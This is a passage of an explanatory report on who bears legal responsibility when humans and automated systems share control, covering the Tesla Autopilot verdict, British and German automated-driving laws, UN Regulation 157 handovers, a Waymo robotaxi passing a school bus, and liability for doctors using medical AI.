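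Boeing no longer blamed the pilots in these cases. In 2021 it had accepted sole liability for compensating most of the Ethiopian victims' families, who in return gave up claims for punitive damages, which are meant to punish the defendant. *Widow of UN worker killed in 2019 Boeing 737 Max crash* (Finn, 2026) reports that Ryan's widow, Naoise Connolly Ryan, heard the company admit complete responsibility in open court for the first time at the August trial.

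That admission cleared the crew of liability, but it also meant the juries had to decide only the value of each family's loss, not who had chosen to rely on a single sensor or left MCAS out of the manual. Stumo's family had sought punitive damages from Boeing executives and suppliers, and planned to appeal after a judge dismissed those claims, according to Michigan Public's *Jury orders Boeing to pay $49.5 million* (2026).

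## Supervised driving: Tesla's Autopilot and the driver's power to override

Boeing eventually accepted sole liability for compensating the families of the Ethiopian crash victims. Tesla, by contrast, argued after one of its cars killed a woman in Florida in 2019 that the driver, who could have overridden the car at any moment, was entirely to blame. In August 2025 a jury assigned Tesla a third of the fault.

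The car was using Autopilot, Tesla's name for a set of driver-assistance features. Its cruise control holds a set speed and slows down behind other vehicles, while Autosteer keeps the car in its lane. Autopilot is level 2 on the engineering body SAE's scale of driving automation, which runs from 0 to 5. At this level, the car steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver must watch the road and correct its mistakes. Because the driver can always step in, they are normally responsible for what the car does.

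### Three ways to override the car

A driver can override Autopilot with the steering wheel, the brake or the accelerator. On a 2019 Model S with both features on, each had a different effect:

| What the driver does | Who steers afterwards | Who controls the speed afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Turns the wheel firmly | The driver | The car, which still slows down behind other vehicles |
| Presses the brake | The driver | The driver |
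| Presses the accelerator lightly | The car | The driver, until they release the pedal and the car returns to its set speed |

Only the brake turns off all of the automation. After either of the other two overrides, the driver has to remember which half of the driving is still automatic. De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink (2022), in *Shared control versus traded control in driving*, list loss of "mode awareness" among six common pitfalls of automation. A person who has lost it acts correctly for one mode while the machine is in another.

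The accelerator is the easiest override to misunderstand. Drivers need it, for instance to overtake or to keep going when the car slows for no reason, but the cruise control stops braking while they press the pedal. After six seconds, the Model S displayed a dashboard message about this.

### The crash on Card Sound Road

On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving his Model S along Card Sound Road, a few miles from his home in Key Largo. The two-lane road is mostly unlit and ends at a T-junction with a stop sign and a flashing red light. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, had parked a Chevrolet Tahoe on the far side and were standing beside it.

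The *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), which the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida issued shortly before the trial, describes what happened. Autopilot limited the car to 45 miles per hour on this kind of road, but McGee pressed the accelerator and reached 62. He never pushed the pedal more than a fifth of the way down, so Autopilot stayed on and kept steering. Sixty-six seconds before the collision, the dashboard showed a message that the cruise control would not brake.

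McGee then dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, the Tahoe and a pedestrian, but did not brake or warn him about them. Autopilot shut itself off 1.65 seconds before the impact, when the car was about 150 feet away, and showed a visual alert. The Model S hit the Tahoe, which struck the couple. Benavides Leon died and Angulo was seriously injured.

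McGee accepted that he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet if he had been looking. At 62 miles per hour, that gave him about eleven seconds.

McGee testified that he expected the car to stop for a parked vehicle, but his foot on the accelerator kept the cruise control from braking. He had not decided to drive through the junction, so this was not a struggle for control like the one between the Toulouse operators and their robot. The HAVEit engineers had worried about the same kind of misunderstanding over steering, where the driver relies on the software to steer while the software leaves the steering to the driver.

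Mixing human and automatic control was probably worse than using either alone. If the car had kept control of its speed, it would have reached the junction at 45 miles per hour, with about half the energy it actually had. If McGee had been steering, he would have had a stronger reason to look up.

Automatic emergency braking, a separate function that brakes hard just before a likely collision, did not activate, although it could work at up to 90 miles per hour. Tesla and the victims' side disagreed about whether the driver had disabled it by pressing the accelerator, and this remains unclear. Alan Moore, an expert witness for the victims, never firmly concluded that the function should have activated.

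### The arguments over fault

Angulo and the family of Benavides Leon argued that the car was defective because it lacked geofencing (which uses the car's location to restrict where a feature works), a camera to check that the driver was watching the road, and automatic braking for hazards outside the car's lane. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which defends Tesla, summarises their argument.

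The argument for geofencing drew on Tesla's manual, which described Autosteer as only for highways and limited-access roads. Yet the car let McGee switch it on along a two-lane country road. Tesla replied that the driver decides when to use a level 2 system.

The argument for a camera was that Autopilot's check for hands on the wheel could miss a distracted driver. By Tesla's account, McGee was holding the wheel with one hand and searching for his phone with the other, so the check would not have detected his distraction. But in three months of ownership he had already collected 23 "strikeouts", which suspend Autopilot after a driver ignores repeated warnings. He often got around a strikeout by pulling over, shifting into Park and back into Drive, and switching Autopilot on again. On the day of the crash he already had one strikeout and was one chime away from another. Tesla had recorded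 all this but had not significantly restricted his use of the system.

Tesla (2025) made its fullest case after the trial, when it asked the judge to overturn the verdict. It argued that no car on sale in 2019 could have prevented the crash, that no car would have stopped while its driver was telling it to go, and that McGee had ignored or overridden every safety feature. It added that a company should not be punished for offering a safety feature that a few reckless drivers misuse, because manufacturers would then stop offering such features.

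Florida law judges a design by what was technically possible when the product was made, so other carmakers' designs mattered. The victims' experts had not named a car from 2019 with all three features, but General Motors had been selling a Cadillac since 2017 whose hands-free system worked only on mapped highways and used a camera to watch the driver. Two of the three features were therefore available, though not yet common. Tesla's argument is stronger for the third, braking for objects outside the lane. This feature would also have caused more false alarms, and the Chamber of Commerce pointed out that a car that brakes unnecessarily may be hit from behind.

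The two sides also disagreed about whether Autopilot had affected McGee's behaviour. People drop phones in ordinary cars, and other drivers have run the same stop sign without Autopilot. Mary Cummings, another expert for the victims, believed that McGee had reached for the phone because he trusted the car to cope, but she conceded that nobody could know whether he would have done so without Autopilot. McGee's own evidence helped both sides, because he said he knew it was his job to notice stop signs but had also thought the car would help him avoid collisions.

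Tesla's publicity may have encouraged that belief. In one of its videos, Tesla said that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons". Two days before the crash, its chief executive, Elon Musk, said that drivers who intervene were like lift operators, whom automatic lifts had made unnecessary. There is no evidence that McGee saw or heard either statement, and he did not think Musk's statements had influenced his purchase. He had probably watched other videos online, including one of people driving Teslas without using their hands. This does not prove that the advertising misled him, but it makes his trust in the car easier to understand.

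### How the jury reached 243 million dollars

In an earlier trial over a fatal crash linked to Autopilot, a jury cleared Tesla after hearing that the driver had been drinking. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* notes that the Benavides case was the first in which the victim was neither driving the Tesla nor riding in it.

On 1 August 2025 the jury in Miami put 67 per cent of the fault on McGee and 33 per cent on Tesla. It valued the victims' losses at about $129 million, of which Tesla owed its 33 per cent. The jury then added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone:

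| | Full loss | Tesla's part |
|---|---|---|
| Benavides Leon's family | $59 million | $19.5 million |
| Dillon Angulo | $70 million | $23.1 million |
| Punitive damages | – | $200 million |
| **Total** | **$129 million** | **$242.6 million** |

More than four fifths of the $243 million verdict against Tesla is punitive damages. Tesla's 33 per cent share of the compensatory damages alone would have cost it less than the $60 million for which it could have settled before the trial, according to Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash*. McGee, the driver, had already settled with the plaintiffs and was not a defendant.

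The verdict is hard to read as a clear ruling on any one design choice, because the jury heard about three missing features, inadequate warnings, Musk's statements and Tesla's handling of the crash data. Tesla complained that the last two had prejudiced the jury. In October 2025, after the verdict, the judge penalised Tesla for "willful" violations, because an independent researcher had recovered crash data that the company had told the victims' lawyers did not exist (Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*). A car's own record is often the best evidence of what the driver and the car each did, and the manufacturer usually holds it.

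### The appeal

Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026. She found that the evidence "more than supports" it and that Tesla had raised no new arguments, as Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama.

The attorneys general of those three states filed a brief supporting Tesla on 9 July 2026. They asked the court to rule for Tesla outright or order a new trial. If the court upheld Tesla's liability, they wanted it to remove the punitive damages or limit them to three times the compensatory damages. They argued that excessive punitive damages discourage useful innovation and that Bloom should have applied a limit in Florida law. That limit would reduce the punitive damages to about $128 million and the total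 to about $170 million.

Tesla has argued that the US Constitution allows punitive damages no larger than the compensation, and that the jury overvalued the victims' losses. If the court accepted both arguments but still held Tesla liable, the company would owe about $46 million. Tesla also relies on a Florida state court's decision in early 2025 to reject punitive damages in a similar Autopilot case. Florida allows punitive damages against a manufacturer only for a disregard for life comparable to manslaughter. That standard is hard to meet against a company whose product, by the jury's figures, was the smaller cause of the crash.

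The appeals court does not seem to have ruled yet. A bill in the Florida Senate would have limited the liability of companies that make such systems, but it died in committee in March 2026.

### A Texas driver who pressed the pedal to the floor

In July 2026 the NTSB reported on another fatal crash in which a driver had pressed the accelerator. A Tesla Model 3 drove into a family's house in Texas and killed a 76-year-old woman. Investigators found that the driver "overrode" Autopilot by pushing the pedal all the way down, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*.

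McGee had pressed the accelerator lightly, which left the car steering while his mind was elsewhere. Pressing the pedal all the way down is a much clearer command, and it leaves less room to argue that the automation caused the crash. But it doesn't show what the driver intended, because people in any car sometimes press the accelerator when they mean to brake. A driver who made that mistake would deserve less blame than one who meant to speed up.

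The Texas crash also raises the question of whether a car should obey such a command. Software that ignored the accelerator whenever it detected a wall ahead would prevent some of these crashes, but if the detection were wrong, it could strand a driver trying to get out of the way of a lorry. Inagaki and Sheridan distinguish this kind of hard protection from soft protection, which leaves the decision to the driver. A car could, for example, make the pedal stiffer or require a second push.

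### Sharing control or trading it

Some engineers think the problem starts earlier, with the decision to have the car drive while a person watches. In 1978, Sheridan and Verplank distinguished sharing control, in which a human and a computer work on the same task at the same time, from trading control, in which they take turns. Autopilot and the driver mostly trade control. On Card Sound Road, McGee had taken over the speed and left the steering to the car, so both were active, but on different tasks.

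The best-known form of shared control in cars is haptic, meaning it works through touch. The steering wheel gently pushes towards the course the software has calculated, and the driver, still holding the wheel, can follow the push or resist it. A warning light is not shared control, because it leaves the whole action to the driver.

De Winter and colleagues' paper is a written version of a debate about the two approaches that they have held in front of their students for ten years. One of them defends haptic shared control as a remedy for the pitfalls of automation. It is meant to keep drivers involved, so that they notice when the software reaches its limits. A driver who feels the wheel pulling the wrong way does not first have to look up and work out what the car is doing.

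Another of the three responds that traded control is a more promising way to make roads safer than shared control. De Winter and a colleague had already written in 2011 that shared control improves performance only slightly over manual driving. Automatic emergency braking, a form of traded control, takes over briefly in an emergency and does not need hours of supervision. Another drawback of shared control is that a driver who disagrees with the software has to push against it.

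Research has not settled whether sharing or trading control works better. One review found 129 experiments on how quickly drivers take back control from an automated car, but only a few studies have compared sharing and trading directly. The three eventually agree, based on judgement rather than experiment, that trading works better in simple surroundings and sharing in moderately complex ones. That view would favour letting the car drive on a quiet motorway and keeping the driver's hands and attention engaged on a road like Card Sound Road, where pedestrians walk and vehicles often stop at the side.

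### How people divide the blame

Because a jury judges one crash after weeks of evidence, experiments with invented crashes give a better idea of how people divide blame in general. Awad and colleagues (2020), in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, asked people about cases in which a car killed a pedestrian. Each car had a main driver and a second driver that could override the first. In some cases the main driver was a person and the second a machine, and in others the roles were reversed.

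The researchers varied who made a mistake. In some cases, the main driver was on a safe course and the second driver intervened and hit the pedestrian. Only the second driver had made a mistake, and participants blamed that driver more, whether it was a person or a machine. In other cases, the main driver was heading for the pedestrian and the second driver failed to intervene, so both had made a mistake. Participants then put less of the blame on the machine.

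Awad and colleagues concluded that juries might be too lenient towards faulty automated cars, and that national rules might regulate them better. The Miami jury followed this pattern when it assigned McGee twice as much fault as Tesla. The $200 million it awarded in punitive damages does not look lenient, but the participants in the experiment saw no company documents or executives' promises that might have angered them.

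A second study, Beckers and colleagues' *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes that they cannot reasonably avoid* (2022), found that people mostly do not make allowances for a driver whose attention the automation has dulled. Participants recognised that automation had left the driver less able to prevent the crash, but still blamed the driver most. This is direct evidence for the tendency that Elish described with her term "moral crumple zone". McGee is a poor example of a moral crumple zone, however, because he had the time and the means to stop.

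### Should the driver answer for the car?

The case for holding the driver responsible is that the rule is clear. Everybody knows before the journey that the driver has to watch the road, and the driver has agreed to do so. A Tesla owner has to enable Autosteer on the touchscreen while parked, and each time it starts, the car displays a message to hold the wheel and be ready to take over. McGee said that he had understood this. Unlike the Lion Air crew, he knew that the system existed, and he could have stopped the car by pressing the brake.

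The rule may also make people more careful. De Winter and colleagues cite some experiments in which automated driving improved drivers' awareness of the road, probably because motivated drivers used the attention they saved to look around. The prospect of paying for a crash is one source of such motivation.

However, Bainbridge pointed out in 1983 that people cannot watch reliably for long when nothing happens, and better software makes the task harder. Guy Mangiamele, who directs a company that tests cars, praises Tesla's progress but expects its newer system, Full Self-Driving, to get something wrong eventually, perhaps after 500 or 1,000 miles. At 50 miles per hour, the driver would watch the car drive correctly for 10 or 20 hours before having to correct it.

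Carscoops' *Self-Driving Tech Was Supposed To Be Safer*, which quotes him, also describes a crash that resembles McGee's. Kyle Shanahan, an American football coach, had used Full Self-Driving for years. In 2026 he bent down to pick up his phone, wrongly believing the system was on, and his car veered into oncoming traffic. He took full responsibility. Unlike Shanahan's car, McGee's was steering itself, but both men had come to trust the car enough to look away.

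A manufacturer can be fairly sure that some drivers will look away, even if it cannot know which ones. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, concluded that Autopilot's controls did not do enough to keep drivers attentive, while the system's ability encouraged them to trust it. NHTSA also criticised the name. In a survey that Tesla commissioned in Germany, 47 of 675 drivers (7 per cent) thought the car could drive itself, a small share that would still amount to many people on the road.

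In December 2023, Tesla responded to NHTSA's findings with a recall that updated the software on about two million cars. Cummings thought the update would probably have locked McGee out of Autopilot on the day of the crash. The update did not confine Autosteer to the roads it was designed for, and NHTSA opened another investigation after noting twenty crashes in updated cars.

The driver's agreement with Tesla also does not cover other people on the road, such as Benavides Leon and Angulo, who had not bought the car or accepted any terms. If the driver alone is liable, a victim's compensation depends on that driver's insurance and savings, and the manufacturer has less reason to spend money on keeping drivers attentive.

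The Miami verdict contradicts the common view, repeated by Carscoops, that the driver alone is liable when using a level 2 system, though the appeals court has yet to rule. Dividing the fault seems fairer than blaming only McGee or only Tesla, because McGee could easily have prevented the crash and Tesla had 23 recorded reasons to expect that he might not be watching. But nobody knew how the fault would be divided until more than six years after the crash. Some countries have passed laws that release the person at the wheel from responsibility while the car drives itself, but those laws do not cover cars that a driver must supervise.

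## Driving laws that name the responsible party in advance

Britain and Germany have passed laws for cars that drive themselves while nobody watches the road, to try to settle who is responsible before a crash instead of leaving it to a jury years later. Britain holds a company responsible instead of the person in the driver's seat. Germany still calls that person the driver but requires less of them.

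### Britain: a company answers for the driving

Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* starts with a test, which a car passes if its makers designed it to travel autonomously and it can do so safely and legally. A car travels autonomously if its equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring the car or its surroundings in order to step in immediately. Tesla's Autopilot would fail because its driver has to keep watch and be ready to step in.

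Every approved car must have an "authorised self-driving entity", a company that is responsible for how the car drives. This will usually be the manufacturer or the software developer. It must show that it is reputable and has enough money to meet its obligations. If its cars break traffic rules, the government can fine it, order it to correct the fault, or withdraw the approval.

Some of these cars will need a person to take over at times. The Act calls this person the "user-in-charge" while they are in the car and in a position to control it, but the car is driving itself. A user-in-charge commits no offence through the way the car drives, so they cannot be prosecuted if it runs a red light. They still have a driver's other duties, such as insuring the car. The immunity ends when they take control, or when the car has asked them to take over (a "transition demand") and the time allowed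 has run out.

Other vehicles, such as a delivery van that travels empty, will have no user-in-charge. These need a licensed operator as well as an authorised company. The company is responsible for the driving, while the operator oversees the vehicle and deals with problems such as a breakdown. One firm may hold both roles.

An earlier British law, from 2018, requires the insurer to compensate the victim if an insured car causes an accident while driving itself. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault, such as the manufacturer. Unlike the family of Naibel Benavides Leon in Florida, the victim does not have to prove that the software was defective.

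As of late 2026, the immunity is not in force, and no court has yet had to decide its limits. The government cannot approve any car until it issues a statement of safety principles. Carrilho, writing for the policy tracker Net Zero Compare in September 2026, gives 2027 as the target for implementing the Act.

### Germany: a driver who may look away

Germany amended its Road Traffic Act in 2017 to allow cars that drive themselves but may hand control back. Whoever switches the system on remains the driver in law, even with their hands off the wheel. They may turn their attention away from the road, but they must stay alert enough to take over without undue delay when the car prompts them to, or when they notice, or should notice from obvious circumstances, that the system can no longer work as intended.

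The second duty is harder to fulfil. A driver who is reading e-mail has not been told to watch the road, yet a court may later decide that a burst tyre or a sudden snowstorm was too obvious to miss. The driver therefore still has to do a little of the monitoring that Bainbridge thought people could not do reliably. According to a summary by the law firm Ashurst, the car must also alert the driver early enough, indicate its own malfunctions and let the driver switch the system off at any time.

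German law also makes a car's registered keeper, normally its owner, liable for accidents without proof of fault. Legislators kept this rule for automated cars and doubled the liability limits, the law firm Gleiss Lutz notes. The limit for deaths and injuries rose from 5 to 10 million euros.

A second amendment, in 2021, allowed driverless vehicles in operating areas that German state authorities approve. Each vehicle needs a "technical supervisor", a person who can remotely switch it off and approve manoeuvres. The keeper must fill this role but may delegate it, according to the Library of Congress (2021).

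The supervisor does not watch the whole journey. If a broken-down lorry blocks the lane and the vehicle can pass only by crossing a solid white line, the vehicle must stop safely, propose a manoeuvre and send the supervisor the data needed to judge it. The vehicle must also check any manoeuvre the supervisor orders, and refuse it if it would endanger people. Unlike in Toulouse, neither the supervisor nor the vehicle can take over. The vehicle passes the lorry only if the supervisor approves the manoeuvre and the vehicle's check finds no danger to people.

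Both German amendments are in force, so Germany's scheme applies on the road while Britain's still awaits its detailed rules.

### A transition demand, second by second

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets the most precise timetable for a handover. It covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways and similar roads. The original version limited these systems to 60 kilometres per hour, and the limit has been 130 since January 2023. The regulation took effect in January 2021 and has 57 parties, according to the United Nations treaty record (2020).

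Suppose a car is travelling at 130 kilometres per hour while its driver watches a film on the dashboard screen, and its sensors detect roadworks that the car cannot handle.

- **0 seconds.** The car issues the transition demand as soon as it detects the roadworks. A visual signal appears, with a picture of hands on a steering wheel, together with a sound or a vibration. The film stops. The car keeps driving and may slow down, but it normally may not stop yet.
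- **4 seconds.** By now the warning must have become stronger, and it must include something the driver can feel, such as a vibrating seat.
- **10 seconds.** If the driver has not responded, the car may begin a "minimum risk manoeuvre", but normally no earlier than this. It switches on the hazard lights and brakes, generally no harder than 4 metres per second squared. If it is able to change lanes safely, it heads for the hard shoulder or another safer place. Otherwise it stops in its lane.
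- **About 19 seconds.** At that rate of braking, a car that has not slowed down earlier comes to a halt roughly 520 metres from where the warning began. The system switches off, and the car does not move again until somebody drives it.

For a planned event, such as a motorway exit, the warning has to come early enough for the whole sequence to finish before the car gets there. After a severe failure, the car may begin to stop at once.

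Touching a control is not always enough to take over. During a transition demand, the driver can take over by holding the wheel if the system also confirms that they are attentive, for instance from the direction of their gaze. They can also take over by steering firmly, or by braking or accelerating while holding the wheel. Pressing the accelerator without holding the wheel does not switch the system off, but it triggers a transition demand if the pressure is clearly deliberate. The UN rules also forbid the car to switch to a lesser form of continuous assistance when the system turns off, so the driver then has the whole driving task, whereas McGee controlled only the speed.

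The car may reduce or ignore a driver's input if it detects that the input is about to cause a collision, and it may delay a handover until an emergency manoeuvre is over. This is the hard protection that drivers in Inagaki and Sheridan's study disliked.

### Whether ten seconds is enough

Most drivers need less than ten seconds to take over the controls. In a 2017 simulator study by Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton, 26 drivers were asked to take over with no emergency and no deadline. They took a median of about 4.6 seconds with no other task and 6.1 seconds while reading. But the times ranged from 2 to almost 26 seconds, so a few drivers would still have been getting ready when the car began to stop.

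A driver can satisfy the UN test by gripping the wheel and looking ahead, but driving well again takes longer. Natasha Merat and colleagues found in 2014 that drivers in a simulator needed about 35 to 40 seconds before their steering settled. A driver can therefore become responsible for the car about half a minute before they are driving as well as usual.

The next table shows who is responsible for the driving at each stage. It uses ten seconds for Britain too, but this is an assumption because the government will set the actual period when it approves a car.

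| Stage | What the car does | Britain | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the demand | Drives | The authorised company | The driver only if they missed an obvious reason to take over |
| Up to 10 seconds, no response | Drives and warns | The authorised company | The driver, once the delay becomes unreasonable |
| The driver takes over | Switches off | The driver | The driver |
| After 10 seconds, no response | Stops itself | The user-in-charge, whose immunity has ended | The driver, for failing to take over |

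In Germany, the car's keeper also owes compensation in every row, whatever the driver did. In the last row, the oddest for both countries, the car is still steering and braking, but the person who ignored its request to take over is now legally responsible as a driver. That seems fair if the person kept watching a film but unfair if they had a stroke, though a court would probably excuse them in that case. The British company still has duties too, since its car must cope safely with a person who never responds.

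Regulation 157 covers one kind of system on one kind of road. In early 2026, UN vehicle experts agreed the text of a much broader regulation on automated driving, which also covers vehicles without a driver. It relies less on fixed times for a particular feature and more on a "safety case", the manufacturer's documented argument that its system is safe. Manufacturers must also manage safety throughout the vehicle's life and report on how it performs in traffic. Liability remains a matter for national law.

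### The school bus in Austin

A car without a driver cannot issue a transition demand to anyone on board. When its software cannot determine what to do, the car can stop or send a question to a person in an office. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a case in which that person gave the wrong answer.

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, to pick up pupils. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out, so Texas law required traffic to stop and wait. An empty Jaguar belonging to Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, came from the opposite direction and was the first vehicle to stop. The car's software then sent a question to Waymo's remote assistance staff: "is this a school bus with active signals?"

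An agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No", and the Jaguar drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles passed the bus during the same stop, four before the Jaguar moved off and one behind it. Nobody was hurt. The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause.

### Who had the final decision

Formally, the car made the decision. In a letter published by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026), Waymo explained that its remote agents provide information or advice, which the software can use or reject. They don't watch the cars continuously or steer them. About 70 agents, half in the United States and half in the Philippines, are on duty at any time for a fleet of more than 3,000 vehicles. Waymo wrote that most questions are resolved before an agent answers.

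Senator Edward J. Markey's office doubts that this power to reject advice offers much protection. In *Remote Back Seat Operators*, its report on seven companies, the office points out that all seven expected their cars to ignore dangerous advice, but that the car in Austin followed it.

The car can check some kinds of advice better than others. If an agent suggests a route, the car's sensors can show that it is blocked. In an example Waymo gives, a car delayed a suggested route because a cyclist was approaching. In Austin, the software sent the agent a question it had been unable to resolve itself, so it had less basis for rejecting the answer. The agent did not control the car, but the answer determined what the car did, much as Oko's alarm might have determined what Petrov did if he had believed it.

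The car's first action, stopping, was also correct. A rule requiring it to stay stopped whenever its own sensors still showed a possible stop arm would have prevented the violation, though the car would sometimes have waited needlessly.

Markey's staff also asked whether the agent lacked a US driving licence or had received an outdated picture. The NTSB placed the agent in Michigan, so Waymo's use of staff in the Philippines does not explain the mistake. Connection delay is also an unlikely cause, because Waymo reports a median of about 150 milliseconds each way for its American centres, and the stop arms were still out when the car moved.

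Some companies give their remote staff more power. Tesla told the senator that its operators can, as a last resort, drive a robotaxi directly at up to 10 miles per hour. Waymo has a tool for moving a stranded car off a fast road at 2 miles per hour, but had never used it outside training. The safety researcher Phil Koopman rejects the distinction between advising and driving. In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* (2026), he argues that all robotaxis have remote drivers and that the industry is postponing the question of who is accountable for them. He is right that the car and its helpers have to be safe together. But calling the agent a driver would put a driver's blame on somebody who answered one question within seconds and could not press the brake. That would make the agent a likely case of Elish's moral crumple zone.

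### Who answered for it

Austin's school district recorded 19 earlier school bus violations by Waymo cars between August and November 2025. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles* explains that under a city ordinance, the penalty goes to the vehicle's registered owner, which is Waymo itself. A penalty for the January incident would also go to Waymo, whether the software or the agent made the mistake.

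A fine does little to establish what went wrong. Waymo had already recalled the software of 3,067 vehicles in December 2025, for a different reason. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) contains the company's account. Waymo had programmed its cars not to obstruct buses and other priority vehicles. A software release in August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what others would do. After that, a car waiting for a school bus could determine that it was in the bus's way and drive on. Waymo installed a correction in November, two months before the Jaguar passed the bus on East Oltorf Street.

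British law would have named the responsible party more directly. Waymo would probably have been both the authorised company and the licensed operator, so it could not have shifted blame between the two roles. In Germany, a technical supervisor would have had to approve a specific manoeuvre rather than answer a question about the bus. This makes the supervisor's role clearer, but also makes the supervisor easier to blame. German law partly offsets this by requiring the vehicle's keeper to insure the supervisor against liability.

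### Who holds the evidence

A rule that makes a company responsible is less useful if the company holds the only record of what happened. The UN rules address this for cars that hand over to a driver. The car must record when and why the system switched on or off, each transition demand (a request for the driver to take over), each emergency manoeuvre and each time the system suppressed the driver's input. The record must survive a serious crash, resist tampering and be readable through a standard socket. It can show, to within about a second, that a demand began at 14:05:10 and that the driver took over eight seconds later. It contains no pictures of the road, so it cannot show whether the car should have noticed the roadworks sooner.

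Germany has required a similar record since 2017. The car stores its position and the time whenever control passes between the driver and the automated system. The data are normally kept for six months, or for three years if there was an accident. The law firm Noerr objected that the draft law did not make clear who had to hand over the data. The driver has no equipment to read them, and the manufacturer has no right of access to a private car. The final law requires the keeper to arrange for accident victims to receive the data they need, though the keeper may still need the manufacturer's help.

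The problem is worse with robotaxis, because one company develops the software, owns the cars, employs or hires the agents and keeps the logs. Waymo records every exchange between a car and an agent in a proprietary database. It declined to give the senator logs of individual incidents, citing trade secrets. All seven companies refused to disclose how often their remote staff step in. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, notes that Waymo must already know whether its cars had been passing school buses all along. Outsiders can only compare totals. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault it corrected, but Austin alone had counted 19 violations, so at least seven had another cause or were missing from Waymo's count.

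In Austin, much of the evidence came from sources other than Waymo. The school buses carried their own cameras, and NHTSA opened its first investigation after a media report about a bus in Atlanta, according to its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*. Waymo's own monitoring did find what the company later identified as the first case of the software fault, which had brought no citation. Regulators can also demand records that a senator cannot obtain by letter. But few other hazards have an outside camera recording them, and a near miss with a cyclist may leave no record outside the company's servers.

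The objection is a good reason to require independent access to the logs, but a weaker reason to put responsibility back on the person in the car. McGee bore most of the blame in Florida, but Tesla still held the data that the victims needed. Britain's Act makes it a crime for a company to withhold or falsify safety information. Rules that compensate victims without proof of fault reduce how much evidence they need from the company, but neither measure shows whether a repair has worked.

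That question is open in the United States. In November 2026, NHTSA began examining 2,895 Waymo vehicles because most of the reported school bus incidents had happened after the company completed its correction, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). NHTSA will need Waymo's logs to work out how many of the incidents began with the software and how many with a wrong answer from a person.

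## Medical diagnosis: when the doctor and the system disagree

The Waymo car in Austin requested advice from a person and then made the decision itself. In medicine the roles are usually reversed. A program marks a scan as abnormal or recommends a dose, and a doctor decides what to do. The doctor is also the person a patient is most likely to sue.

### How negligence law treats a disagreement

A disagreement can end in four ways, because the program's advice may be right or wrong and the doctor may follow or reject it. The patient can be injured if the doctor follows wrong advice or rejects right advice. The other two outcomes do the patient no harm, so there is nothing to sue over. In a 2019 analysis of American law, the legal scholars Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen argued that when a patient is injured, liability would depend mainly on whether the doctor had provided standard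 care, which is roughly what a competent doctor in the same speciality would have provided.

One example is a doctor choosing a chemotherapy dose for a woman with ovarian cancer. Suppose the standard dose is 900 milligrams every three weeks, and the program recommends either that or 4,500 milligrams.

| | The program recommends the standard dose | The program recommends the larger dose |
|---|---|---|
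| **Right advice, followed** | No injury, no liability | No injury, no liability |
| **Wrong advice, rejected** | No injury, no liability | No injury, no liability |
| **Right advice, rejected** | Injury, and the doctor is probably liable for giving a nonstandard dose | Injury, but the doctor is probably not liable, having given the standard dose |
| **Wrong advice, followed** | Injury, but the doctor is probably not liable, having given the standard dose | Injury, and the doctor is probably liable for giving a nonstandard dose |

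A doctor who gives the standard dose is fairly safe from liability, whatever the program recommended. This gives doctors a reason to use the program only to confirm what they would have done anyway, so patients lose the benefit of any advice that is better than current practice. Even so, Gerke called confirmation the safest use of AI in an interview with Medical Economics (2025).

If enough competent doctors follow such programs, however, following them becomes part of standard care. HealthExec reports that Price and his colleagues expected doctors to be able to cite a program's advice in their defense well before courts held anyone liable for rejecting it. American law often protects a doctor who follows a "respectable minority" of the profession, so an older practice can remain defensible after most doctors have abandoned it. Michael Froomkin, Ian Kerr and Joelle Pineau worried that once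 rejecting advice became risky, doctors might defer routinely and lose the skill to notice a bad recommendation, much as Bainbridge's plant operators lost theirs.

The doctor may not be the only defendant. An American hospital is usually liable for its employees' negligence, but many hospital doctors are independent contractors, which complicates a claim against the hospital. A patient could also argue that the hospital was careless in choosing or supervising the program. As of mid-2024, courts had not ruled directly on liability for medical AI, so this analysis rests on general legal principles.

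### What mock jurors think of the doctor

In the United States, lay jurors decide the malpractice cases that go to trial, and they may not reason as legal scholars predict. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) gave each of about 2,000 American adults one version of the chemotherapy case. In every version, the dose harmed the patient. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision, so a higher rating meant less risk of liability.

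In 2023 and 2024, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues repeated the experiment and added two German groups (*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, 2026). German courts rely heavily on medical experts they appoint themselves, so doctors' opinions matter more there than laypeople's.

| Dose given | Program's advice | US public, 2020 | US public, 2023 | German doctors | German public |
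|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard (followed) | 5.77 | 5.45 | 6.03 | 5.24 |
| Standard | Larger (rejected) | 4.55 | 5.03 | 5.79 | 4.94 |
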